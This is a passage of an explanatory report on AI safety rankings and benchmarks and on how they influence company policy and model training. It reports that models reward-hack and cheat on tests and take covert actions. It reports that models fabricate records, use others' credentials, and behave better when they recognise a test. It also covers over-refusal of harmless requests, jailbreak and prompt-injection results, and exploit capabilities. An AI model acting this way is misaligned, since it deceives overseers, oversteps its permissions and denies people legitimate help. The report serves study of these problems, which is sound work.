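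OpenAI updated its whistleblowing policy in January 2026, and Anthropic published a new version of its policy by March. Both updates followed the winter edition of the index, but they also followed California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models that took effect in January. SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers to the authorities and requires companies to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. Meta told the institute that it was drafting a procedure for reports of any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk. This wording is almost identical to SB 53's, so Meta was probably working from the law.

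The institute's checklist for these policies also helps separate the two causes. No company received any points on five of its 29 items: watching for retaliation after an investigation ends, measuring how well the system works, setting rules for keeping and deleting reports, keeping secure records, and having an outsider certify the system. None of these is among the SB 53 duties that the institute summarises. A company that wanted a slightly better grade could easily have added a sentence on how long it keeps reports. None did, which suggests that companies are not using the checklist to write their policies. The pattern isn't perfect, because Anthropic also received no points for updating the person who made a report within three months, although SB 53 requires monthly updates.

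The institute itself points to regulation as an alternative cause of the safety frameworks, writing that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Companies had also promised such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and the non-profit SaferAI rates the frameworks separately. The four companies without a framework are Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral. The first three received poor grades in the winter edition but still had no framework six months later. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened their pledges to pause development despite low marks for existential safety.

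Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. It published a more detailed framework and now pays outsiders who find faults related to catastrophic risks. Reviewers date its change of attitude to a reshuffle of its leadership, so embarrassment over its earlier rank may not explain the improvement. The index could have influenced the new executives if they care more about the company's standing than the old ones did, but they may equally have arrived with different views.

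xAI's results on HarmBench are more suggestive. Grok-4's score of 0.40 had pulled down its HELM Safety average in November 2025, but by May 2026 Grok 4.3 scored 0.91. This is the test on which xAI had most to gain, and the improvement came within months of the winter edition. The company was also facing public anger over Grok's sexual images, however, which would have given it a reason to train its models to refuse more requests of every kind.

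The improvement was narrow, judging by other tests. On the Center for AI Safety's test of attacks on agents, where higher scores are worse, Grok 4.3 scored 90.1, almost as badly as the models from DeepSeek and Mistral, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41.5. If xAI had strengthened its safeguards broadly, Grok would probably have done better, although attacks on agents may be harder to stop. The two results are consistent with xAI working on the measured weakness and neglecting a similar one. They are also consistent with ordinary training against familiar harmful requests, and only xAI's internal records could show which explanation is right.

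The institute can at least attract press attention, and it lists *The New York Times*, the *Financial Times*, *Nature* and Reuters among the outlets that covered the winter edition. Press coverage makes a bad grade unpleasant for an executive, but the clearest changes in company policy follow the law more closely than the index. The law and the index may also work together, because the institute gives its reviewers a summary of the relevant laws alongside the evidence, and a company that prepares for those laws will tend to improve its grade without trying to.

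### Rankings of single models

A leaderboard puts narrower pressure on companies than an index does, because it ranks models by their behaviour and doesn't assess company policy. Leaderboards differ a good deal in the behaviour they reward.

MLCommons' AILuminate, which tests single requests, reports five grades instead of exact scores. A small improvement can therefore raise the grade of a model just below a boundary, but it makes no difference that customers can see for a model in the middle of a band. This discourages companies from pursuing meaningless differences in score, but it also reduces the reward for steady progress.

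Customers also can't learn much about how a model holds up under attack from a good score on plain requests. In the institute's tables, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 0.98 on SimpleSafetyTests, which consists of blunt harmful requests, but 0.68 on HarmBench. Mistral's model scored 0.91 and 0.47 on the same two tests. A company that set its priorities by plain-request scores would see little wrong with either model.

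FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, ranks AI models by the estimated cost in dollars of finding a universal jailbreak with its tools. It defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI tested four models with the same attacks under the same conditions, trying to obtain help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

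| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 249 | About $278 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 448 | About $58 |

These counts and costs come from FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). They cover 1,500 attacks on each model, 1,000 of them random combinations of known techniques and 500 based on expert guidance. Grok was cheapest to break on cyberattacks, at $24. The $14,200 figure is a lower bound because the search found no successful attack, so it can't be used to rank Anthropic's model against OpenAI's.

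A cost in dollars can separate models that have similar pass rates. In the institute's tables, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.87 on HarmBench and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.94, a difference that a customer might think hardly matters. On FAR.AI's dollar measure, the gap between Gemini and Anthropic's newer model was at least fiftyfold. Part of the difference arises because HarmBench counts how often a model fails on a fixed set of requests, whereas FAR.AI tests how soon a patient attacker will find a method that works nearly every time. FAR.AI's measure seems more relevant to severe misuse, because an attacker needs only one such method.

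The ranking puts most of its pressure on the companies at the bottom. Anthropic and OpenAI gain little from improving until FAR.AI adds harder attacks, while Google and xAI could gain a great deal from existing defences. FAR.AI intends this, because an attacker refused by one company's model can try another, so overall safety depends heavily on the weakest model available. FAR.AI also warns that a model that withstands its tests may still be insecure. It held some attacks back, and a skilled attacker would probably find more weaknesses than its headline figures show.

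To give the lowest-ranked companies a definite target, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that any leading model should withstand. It includes only attacks that at least some developers already defend against in their products, so a company that fails can hardly argue that the standard is impossible to meet. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems, in which case companies that fail would lose contracts as well as reputation. But because the standard depends on what developers already do, it can't require protection against a risk that every company neglects, even a severe one.

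FAR.AI's announcement mentions no deduction for over-refusal, so a company might improve its rank by making a model refuse legitimate questions from chemists and security staff. *Fortress*, a leaderboard from the AI training data supplier Scale AI, makes that shortcut visible by pairing each malicious prompt with a similar harmless one and showing the over-refusal score beside the risk score. It still ranks models by risk alone, so over-refusal does not lower a model's rank and counts against a company only if readers look at the over-refusal score and decide that it matters.

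### Rankings of agents and their paymasters

In early December 2026, the testing firm Gray Swan extended its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 criteria, including how they behave as agents. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports large differences, with open-weight models doing worst. One criterion is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to get a good score without doing the task. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, compared with 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

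The test has 25 scenarios, so if they count equally, each is worth four percentage points. The gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is smaller than that and may not reflect a real difference. The gap between either of them and Google or xAI is far too large for one or two unusual scenarios to explain. But Google did very well on another criterion. Attacks that hide instructions in a model's input succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for one of Nvidia's Nemotron models. A company can be near the top on one criterion and at the bottom on another, and can choose which result to publicize.

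CheatBench, a Center for AI Safety ranking that also estimates how often models take dishonest shortcuts, gives different results. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Any OpenAI model on that list must therefore have cheated at least 39% of the time, far above the tracker's 0.8%. CheatBench may have tested an older OpenAI model, and the two rankings use different tasks. Both show Grok and Gemini models cheating often, but they differ on who is best, the result companies are most likely to advertise.

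Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's authors, told IT Brew that recent accidents had led him to focus on practical measurements that could help soon and "maybe defer longer-term scientific understanding". Such first-hand accounts are rare, but he attributes the change to accidents and works for a non-profit, so his account doesn't show that rankings have the same effect inside a company.

Funding might affect what a ranking covers and how far people trust it. Gray Swan ranks AI models, and its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which all build such models, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. It also sells software that attacks models to find weaknesses and software that blocks harmful replies, so a bad result on its tracker could bring it a customer. In May 2026, it raised $40 million from investors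 led by Wing Venture Capital and Madrona (Gray Swan, 2026). Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

Gray Swan's results don't appear to favour its clients. Google and xAI did badly on reward hacking, and the Nemotron model did worst against hidden instructions even though Nvidia helped create 12 of the tests. OpenAI's first place on reward hacking deserves an independent check, and CheatBench does not confirm it. But Gray Swan's work with developers also gives its tests an influence that an outsider's leaderboard lacks. Gray Swan says that 11 recent system cards cite its work and that developers use its benchmarks in testing before release. Engineers may therefore see a weakness while they can still fix it, months before it appears in a public ranking.

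The other rankings have different funders. MLCommons is an industry consortium that grades the industry's own models. The Future of Life Institute and FAR.AI are non-profits, and FAR.AI's launch announcement does not name the donors who fund its tests. A non-profit has less reason to please AI companies, but it may have a cause of its own, as the institute's indicator on superintelligence shows.

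Companies can also respond to a ranking by helping to design it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that the two companies drew up a classification of risks, which the testing company Artificial Analysis has built into its safety index. The index tests downloadable and closed models on harmful and legitimate requests and ranks them. Nvidia released the classification with tests and training methods, so that a developer can find a weakness, train the model and measure the result. This is more constructive than refusing to answer a survey, but it also lets companies that build models help decide which risks count, and they will naturally think first of the risks that worry their business customers.

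### Secret test items

These rankings lose their meaning if developers train on the questions. HELM Safety is vulnerable because its five tests use public datasets. Other testers keep some items secret. MLCommons gives developers a practice set of AILuminate prompts and grades models on a hidden one. Scale AI has published only 500 of its 1,010 Fortress prompts, and FAR.AI's withheld attacks serve a similar purpose.

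A benchmark with both public and hidden prompts can show whether a developer has trained on the public ones. Suppose a model gives replies that violate the benchmark's rules on 1% of the public prompts and 5% of the hidden ones, while earlier models did equally well on both. Most likely, the developer trained on the public prompts and the improvement only partly carried over to the hidden ones. A leaderboard that showed the two figures side by side would make this practice embarrassing for developers.

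Test prompts are hard to keep secret. Most leading models run only on their developers' own computers, so testers have to send the hidden prompts to the company whose model they are testing. Unless the company agrees not to store the prompts, it could recognise the test in its logs and train on them before the next edition. Testers can write new prompts each time, but then a change in the score may come from the prompts rather than the model.

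Outsiders also cannot look for faults in hidden items. Barrios and Barrios needed the images in MSSBench to discover that image size gave away the answers. Anyone who doubts Gemini's score of zero on BBQ can download the questions and run them again. With a hidden set, a company that thinks its grade is wrong has to trust the tester or ask for a private review. An independent auditor could check hidden items without publishing them, which is probably the only acceptable way to check prompts about weapons.

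Even perfect secrecy would hide only the wording of AILuminate's prompts. Its 12 hazard categories are public because customers need them to understand the grade. A developer can't memorise the hidden prompts, but it knows which hazards they will cover and which will never affect its grade.

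## How published tests change model training

A developer that knows how a benchmark's grader marks replies can reward the same kinds of reply in training, even if the prompts are secret. The grading rule can then affect how the model behaves as well as where it ranks.

Published tests and training methods have changed together in at least three areas: refusals, factual errors and prompt injection. A shared cause, such as user complaints, could explain both. The best evidence that scoring itself changes a model comes from experiments that alter only the reward.

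### Tests that reward refusing

Suppose one test sends a model 100 harmful requests and counts harmful replies. Another sends 100 harmless requests that sound dangerous and counts refusals. Three imaginary models would score as follows:

| Model | Score on harmful requests | Score on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% |
| Answers everything | 0% | 100% |
| Refuses 95 harmful and 10 harmless requests | 95% | 90% |

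A developer that tested models on only the harmful requests would pick the one that refuses everything, even though it would be useless. That model ranks last on the harmless requests.

XSTest, introduced by Röttger and colleagues in 2023, found that Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of its harmless prompts outright. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with about 80,000 prompts that sound more dangerous than they are. It found that models that refused more of the harmful requests generally refused more of the harmless ones too. Much of the apparent progress on safety was therefore a general reluctance to answer.

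### From refusals to safe-completions

In August 2025, OpenAI described a different training target. Its earlier method taught a model to judge the request and then either comply fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows that this could work badly when the user's purpose was unclear. When asked in neutral technical language how to ignite a firework compound from a distance, OpenAI's o3 was too permissive and gave full specifications. It refused when the same request was worded slightly more suspiciously, which was perhaps too strict.

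The new method, called safe-completions, judges the reply instead. During training, one grader gives the reply a safety score s between 0 and 1, and another gives it a helpfulness score h between 0 and 1. The reward is

r = h × s

A reply can count as helpful if it does what the user asked, or if it explains a refusal well and offers a useful alternative. Here are some invented scores for replies to a request that somebody could misuse:

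| Reply | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with reasons and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Because OpenAI multiplies the two scores, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe violation, and a bare refusal scores close to zero. If OpenAI added them, the dangerous reply would score 1.0 and the bare refusal 1.1, so training would barely favor the refusal.

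OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity. Under the old policy, models were supposed to refuse requests that resembled requests for advice on wrongdoing. The test is now whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier, so a model may describe car thieves' methods in general terms. The model should still refuse if a user states an intention to hurt somebody.

To isolate the effect of the new training, Yuan and colleagues built two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. The safe-completion version was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on clearly benign or malicious ones. Its safe replies to malicious requests were more helpful, by over one point on a four-point scale. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity, although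 the researchers think those extra failures were probably minor.

OpenAI's own models graded these replies, which is a reason for caution. But human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions on 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's replies safe, against 87% for the refusal version. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal version's reply more helpful in 30%.

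The released models differed more. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders judged 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies to carry a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of the unsafe replies from GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI trained with safe-completions. GPT-5 is also a newer and more capable model, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the change in safety training.

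It is harder to say how much public tests influenced this work. Yuan and colleagues cite published research on measuring false refusals, and they included harmless prompts among the 620 to check for over-refusal, so they clearly knew the idea behind XSTest and OR-Bench. But they ran their main comparison on ChatGPT prompts, and they stress the problem of ambiguous requests most. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to act, since people stop using a chatbot that refuses ordinary questions. Public tests probably helped define over-refusal as a fault, but nothing here shows that a poor score on one prompted the work.

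The new target has spread beyond OpenAI. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering a model's replies as it writes them, describes a growing body of research on explanations and safer alternatives to bare refusals. Older tests have trouble with these replies because a partial answer that omits dangerous details is neither a refusal nor full compliance. A grader that looks only for refusals would mark a careful general answer as a failure, and a developer that trained a model to score well on that grader would bring back the bare refusal.

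### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Language models sometimes invent facts and present them confidently, a fault known as hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the field's most popular tests help this fault persist. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI.

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right.

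Now let the test deduct c points for each wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, a guess is worth

p − (1 − p)c

With a penalty of 1, the guess with a 30% chance is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and "I don't know" becomes the better reply. A guess breaks even when p equals c/(1 + c). To make a model answer only when its confidence is above some threshold t, the test should therefore deduct t/(1 − t). That gives a penalty of 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper gives 2 as the penalty for 75%, but its own formula yields 3.)

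Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the threshold, so that developers don't have to guess how much caution a test rewards. They also want this rule added to existing popular tests, because they expect extra hallucination tests to have little effect while all the others reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, scores replies on a ten-point scale, but its guidelines may still rank "I don't know" below a fair reply that contains invented facts.

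The list includes GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, which measure general ability. Laboratories publish scores on tests like these most often, and they leave most shared safety benchmarks out of their system cards. If the argument is right, general ability tests influence models' truthfulness more than safety benchmarks do.

Hallucinations first arise from pretraining rather than from grading. A model learns its facts in pretraining by learning to predict a huge collection of text, and some of those facts follow no pattern that it could work out. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to invent answers to at least 20% of birthday questions. They argue that later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know, but that popular tests penalise developers for doing this.

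### Testing the argument about guessing

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward that gave full marks for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty and none for a wrong answer. Afterwards, the model declined to answer 55.2% of PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and 27.5% of GPQA. It also became more accurate on the questions it did answer. On PopQA it got 40.2% of those right, compared with 22.3% before the training, and on GPQA 60.9%, compared with 49.4%.

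The effect on a ranking would depend on the scoring rule. The next table converts the results into answers per 100 questions. It assumes that the original model, which rarely declined, answered every question.

| Test | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right-or-wrong score | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | 22 | 78 | 0 | 22 | −55 |
| PopQA, after | 18 | 27 | 55 | 18 | −9 |
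| GPQA, before | 49 | 51 | 0 | 49 | −1 |
| GPQA, after | 44 | 28 | 28 | 44 | 16 |

The retrained model gave about a third as many wrong answers on PopQA as the original, but it would rank lower on a leaderboard that counted only correct answers. A company that wanted to advertise its model's accuracy would have reason to release the original.

AA-Omniscience, a factual test that Artificial Analysis introduced in November 2025, uses the rule in the last column. It adds a point for a correct answer, deducts one for a wrong answer, and gives nothing for declining to answer. Scores run from −100 to 100. The scoring matches Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 50%, which is lenient for subjects such as medicine, where a user might want 90% confidence. Artificial Analysis later added the test to its general Intelligence Index, which is closer to what Kalai and colleagues asked for than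 a separate hallucination ranking would be.

A penalty for wrong answers can also reward too much caution. Only three models scored above zero when AA-Omniscience appeared, so a model that answered nothing would have scored zero and beaten all the others. The training reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* has a worse version of this weakness, because a model that always admitted uncertainty would earn full marks. A model that behaves this way on factual questions is like one that refuses every request, and readers need to see the share of correct answers beside the combined score to spot it.

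*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives better evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers varied the reward for answering "I don't know" and this directly shifted the balance between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

Together, these experiments convincingly support the central claim that a model guesses less if its training stops rewarding guesses. They don't show that leaderboards are why commercial models guess. A laboratory sets its own training rewards, so it could give credit for honest uncertainty even if public tests don't. But the tests discourage this, because the laboratory would then have to publish slightly lower accuracy than a rival whose model guesses when uncertain.

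### Prompt injection in system cards

Prompt injection is an attack that hides hostile instructions in material that a model reads. In November 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported the model's results on a Gray Swan test of prompt injection alongside those of OpenAI's and Google's models.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 resisted attacks better than GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. A single attack succeeded against it 4.7% of the time. At least one attack succeeded in 33.6% of cases when the attacker had ten tries, and in 63.0% with 100. For the other two models, the rates were between 12% and 13% for one try and around 90% for 100.

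These figures also imply that some of the test's situations were much harder to attack than others. If every attack had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of ten tries would succeed 38% of the time, which is close to the real result. At least one of a hundred would succeed more than 99% of the time, well above the real 63%. A single pass rate can hide this variation, so a developer could learn more from finding out which situations the model failed in than from the average.

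Some companies later got better results. By December 2026, hidden instructions rarely worked against Google's Gemini 4 Argon on Gray Swan's tracker, and OpenAI had dropped two of its older prompt-injection tests because its models already scored near the maximum.

Google's progress is weak evidence that a rival's published comparison led it to improve. Gray Swan's tests had changed in the meantime, so the earlier and later results aren't directly comparable. Google also had a commercial reason to improve, because it sells agents that read email and web pages, and customers won't trust an agent that a stranger can take control of by sending an email. Testing most clearly affects training through Gray Swan's private work for developers before release, which would probably continue if the public ranking disappeared.

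### How often models recognise a test

All three kinds of test rely on the assumption that a model behaves the same way under test as in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines that assumption. Researchers usually measure it by reading the reasoning a model writes before its answer and counting remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment". The count may be too low, since a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

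At OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, tracked how often o3 wrote that somebody was testing its alignment. They followed the model through the stage of training that improves its abilities, before any safety training. Over that stage, the share of attempts with such a remark rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests and stayed at zero on ability tests. The training included no alignment tests, so o3 can't have picked up the habit by practising on them.

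The model also reasoned more about hidden graders and what might earn a reward, which the researchers call metagaming. This happened even in tasks where its reasoning did not get longer. Public safety benchmarks therefore don't seem to be the main cause of evaluation awareness. A model that learns to work out how its developers will grade a programming task may apply the same skill to a safety test.

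Safety training had mixed effects on metagaming. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of attempts to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test with an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a third test, where a high score would lead to restrictions on the model, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misconduct from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the large improvement in the first test means that the model has better motives or that it has stopped writing about the grader.

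Newer models recognise tests far more often. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in an OpenAI safety test and in similar situations during real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts. They also wrote this, wrongly, in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

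In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explained why this is likely to continue. More capable models are better at noticing inconsistent replies from software tools, artificial data, and obstacles that look deliberately placed. A test that seemed realistic to one generation of models can look obviously fake to the next. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

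### What awareness does to a score

Suppose a model breaks a rule 2% of the time when it recognises a test and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 20% of tests, its measured failure rate will be 16.4%. If the next generation has the same two failure rates but recognises 70% of tests, its measured rate will be 7.4%. The developer would report that failures had fallen by more than half, although users would notice no improvement.

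OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, to study covert actions by AI models, such as withholding or distorting relevant information. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that new training reduced o3's covert actions from 13% of attempts to 0.4%, but also made the model mention more often that it might be in a test. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions increased when the researchers removed these remarks from the model's written reasoning and decreased when they added them. Some of the apparent improvement therefore came from the model recognising the test, though nobody knows how much.

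Anthropic found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by a different method. Its researchers identified patterns of activity inside the model that were associated with fake or suspicious content, and suppressed them. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reports that the model then mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. Because both companies intervened directly, their results are stronger evidence that awareness of being tested improves behaviour than a correlation would be.

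Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. A model's guess about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered most. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, compared with 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection.

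A model that has learned to ignore hostile instructions injected into a web page may also ignore a genuine warning in a file, because both are messages from somebody other than the user. If so, training that improves one safety score could lower another, although these figures don't prove that injection training caused this mistake.

Hsu and Arnesen tested their explanation by varying what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference to its success rate. Telling it the test's correct purpose raised the rate substantially, and telling it the wrong purpose lowered the rate.

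*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an informal experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. When peralice added a line saying that a task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the model's rate of cheating on it fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. This result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, despite seeming to contradict it, because the line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. The work took a couple of days, the main comparison used a single task, and peralice calls the findings tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, which suggests that it had become better at avoiding obvious traps without becoming much more honest.

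Scores can still be useful for comparing models. OpenAI says that models with better results on the warning test also tended to do better in real use. The absolute figures are less reliable because the gap between test results and real use varied by about 27 points, so two models with the same test score could behave very differently with users. This matters most for fixed public benchmarks, because their prompts stay the same while models get better at recognising them. A rising score over several years could reflect safer behaviour, greater awareness of being tested, or both.

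### How laboratories responded

Developers could try to train models not to think about tests, but this might only teach them to hide such thoughts. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that this approach has the same problem as training directly against deception. They also warn that if a developer routinely turns each piece of misconduct it catches into a test and then trains until the model passes, the training may favour models that are good at recognising when they are being watched.

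Laboratories have mostly tried to make tests more realistic. Anthropic now builds some test scenarios from transcripts of its own staff's work and runs them on realistic computer systems, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company admits that its measures of whether models know they are being tested are imperfect, and that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. It therefore plans to keep other arguments for its models' safety, so that it doesn't rely only on how they behave in tests.

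*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI researchers take past conversations, remove identifying details, keep the opening as it was, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. Because the requests came from real people, the model has fewer signs that it is being tested. The method also estimates how often a fault would occur in ordinary use, which a list of unusually hard prompts can't do. It works less well for agents, because another language model has to imitate the replies of software tools, and the agent may notice inconsistencies in them.

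OpenAI also uses AI agents as auditors. The agents change a task repeatedly in search of misconduct, and have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones. When an audit finds a problem that the company's fixed tests miss, researchers confirm it and write a new test for it. OpenAI bases other tests on incidents, and says that models which improved on these tests later behaved more safely in real use. Safety benchmarks are meant to produce this result, but the claim is the company's own and concerns private tests.

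These responses give private tests an advantage over public ones. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness affects evidence from real use less, and that outside researchers generally can't get this evidence because users' conversations are private. A university group can write more realistic prompts, but it can't compare a model's score with what the model did for millions of users the following month. The group may therefore be the last to notice that new models have started to recognise its benchmark.

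## How test results enter release rules and law

Companies use test results in release decisions through frontier safety frameworks, their written rules on what a given result requires. OpenAI, for example, first applied the strictest level of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to a model in September 2026.

### From a test to a designation

OpenAI first decides which dangerous capabilities to track. To qualify, a capability must have a plausible way of causing severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI must also be able to measure the capability with tests whose results closely follow the potential for harm. Three areas qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems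 that speed up AI research.

OpenAI lists other dangers as research categories, including models that copy themselves and resist shutdown, models that undermine their safeguards, and models that deliberately underperform in tests. It promises to study these dangers and develop ways to measure them, but it sets no thresholds for them. Requiring tracked risks to be measurable is defensible because a release rule needs a trigger, but it also gives priority to risks that can be measured. The research categories still have some effect, because a model that reaches a threshold in a tracked area needs a separate report on safeguards against misaligned behaviour.

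Each tracked area has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too.

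OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. Top executives can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. No score triggers the designation automatically.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. The company had concluded this the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation on 1 September, and the company released the model two days later.

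For a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decides what counts as adequate. OpenAI applied this rule to individual workloads rather than to the whole model. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), some training and testing of Astra met the new security requirements by 18 August, while a significant number of other workloads were still paused.

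### What each kind of evidence contributed

OpenAI tested Astra with four public benchmarks, two private tests and expert-led attacks on real software, and hired the security company Irregular to test it too. The table gives the clearest results, along with those of Astra's predecessor where OpenAI or Irregular reported them.

| Evidence | Kind | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: exploiting known browser flaws | Public benchmark | 100% | – |
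| SRE-Bench: working out what a program does without its source code | Public benchmark | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench: breaking software like that used in OpenAI's own systems | Private test | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber: attacking current software and hardware | Irregular's test | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| Attacks on a browser and an operating system | Expert-led test | Both succeeded | – |

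The public benchmarks showed that Astra was much better than its predecessor, but they could not establish that it met the definition of Critical. ExploitBench has 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, so a perfect score doesn't show that it can find unknown flaws. OpenAI also suspects that some of the answers were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that one.

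Another public benchmark, SEC-bench Pro, does test whether a model can discover flaws. OpenAI found that its grader did not reliably detect whether the model had found the intended flaw, so OpenAI added an AI agent to check. Even a relevant public benchmark may therefore need repairs before a company can base a decision on it.

OpenAI built a private version of ExploitBench from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that the software's maintainers didn't know about. This was better evidence because Astra could not have memorised the answers.

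The expert-led tests came closest to meeting the definition. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, some standard tools, a goal, and up to 64 helper agents. Experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack, but the experts found that the test copy of the browser lacked some usual protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user account.

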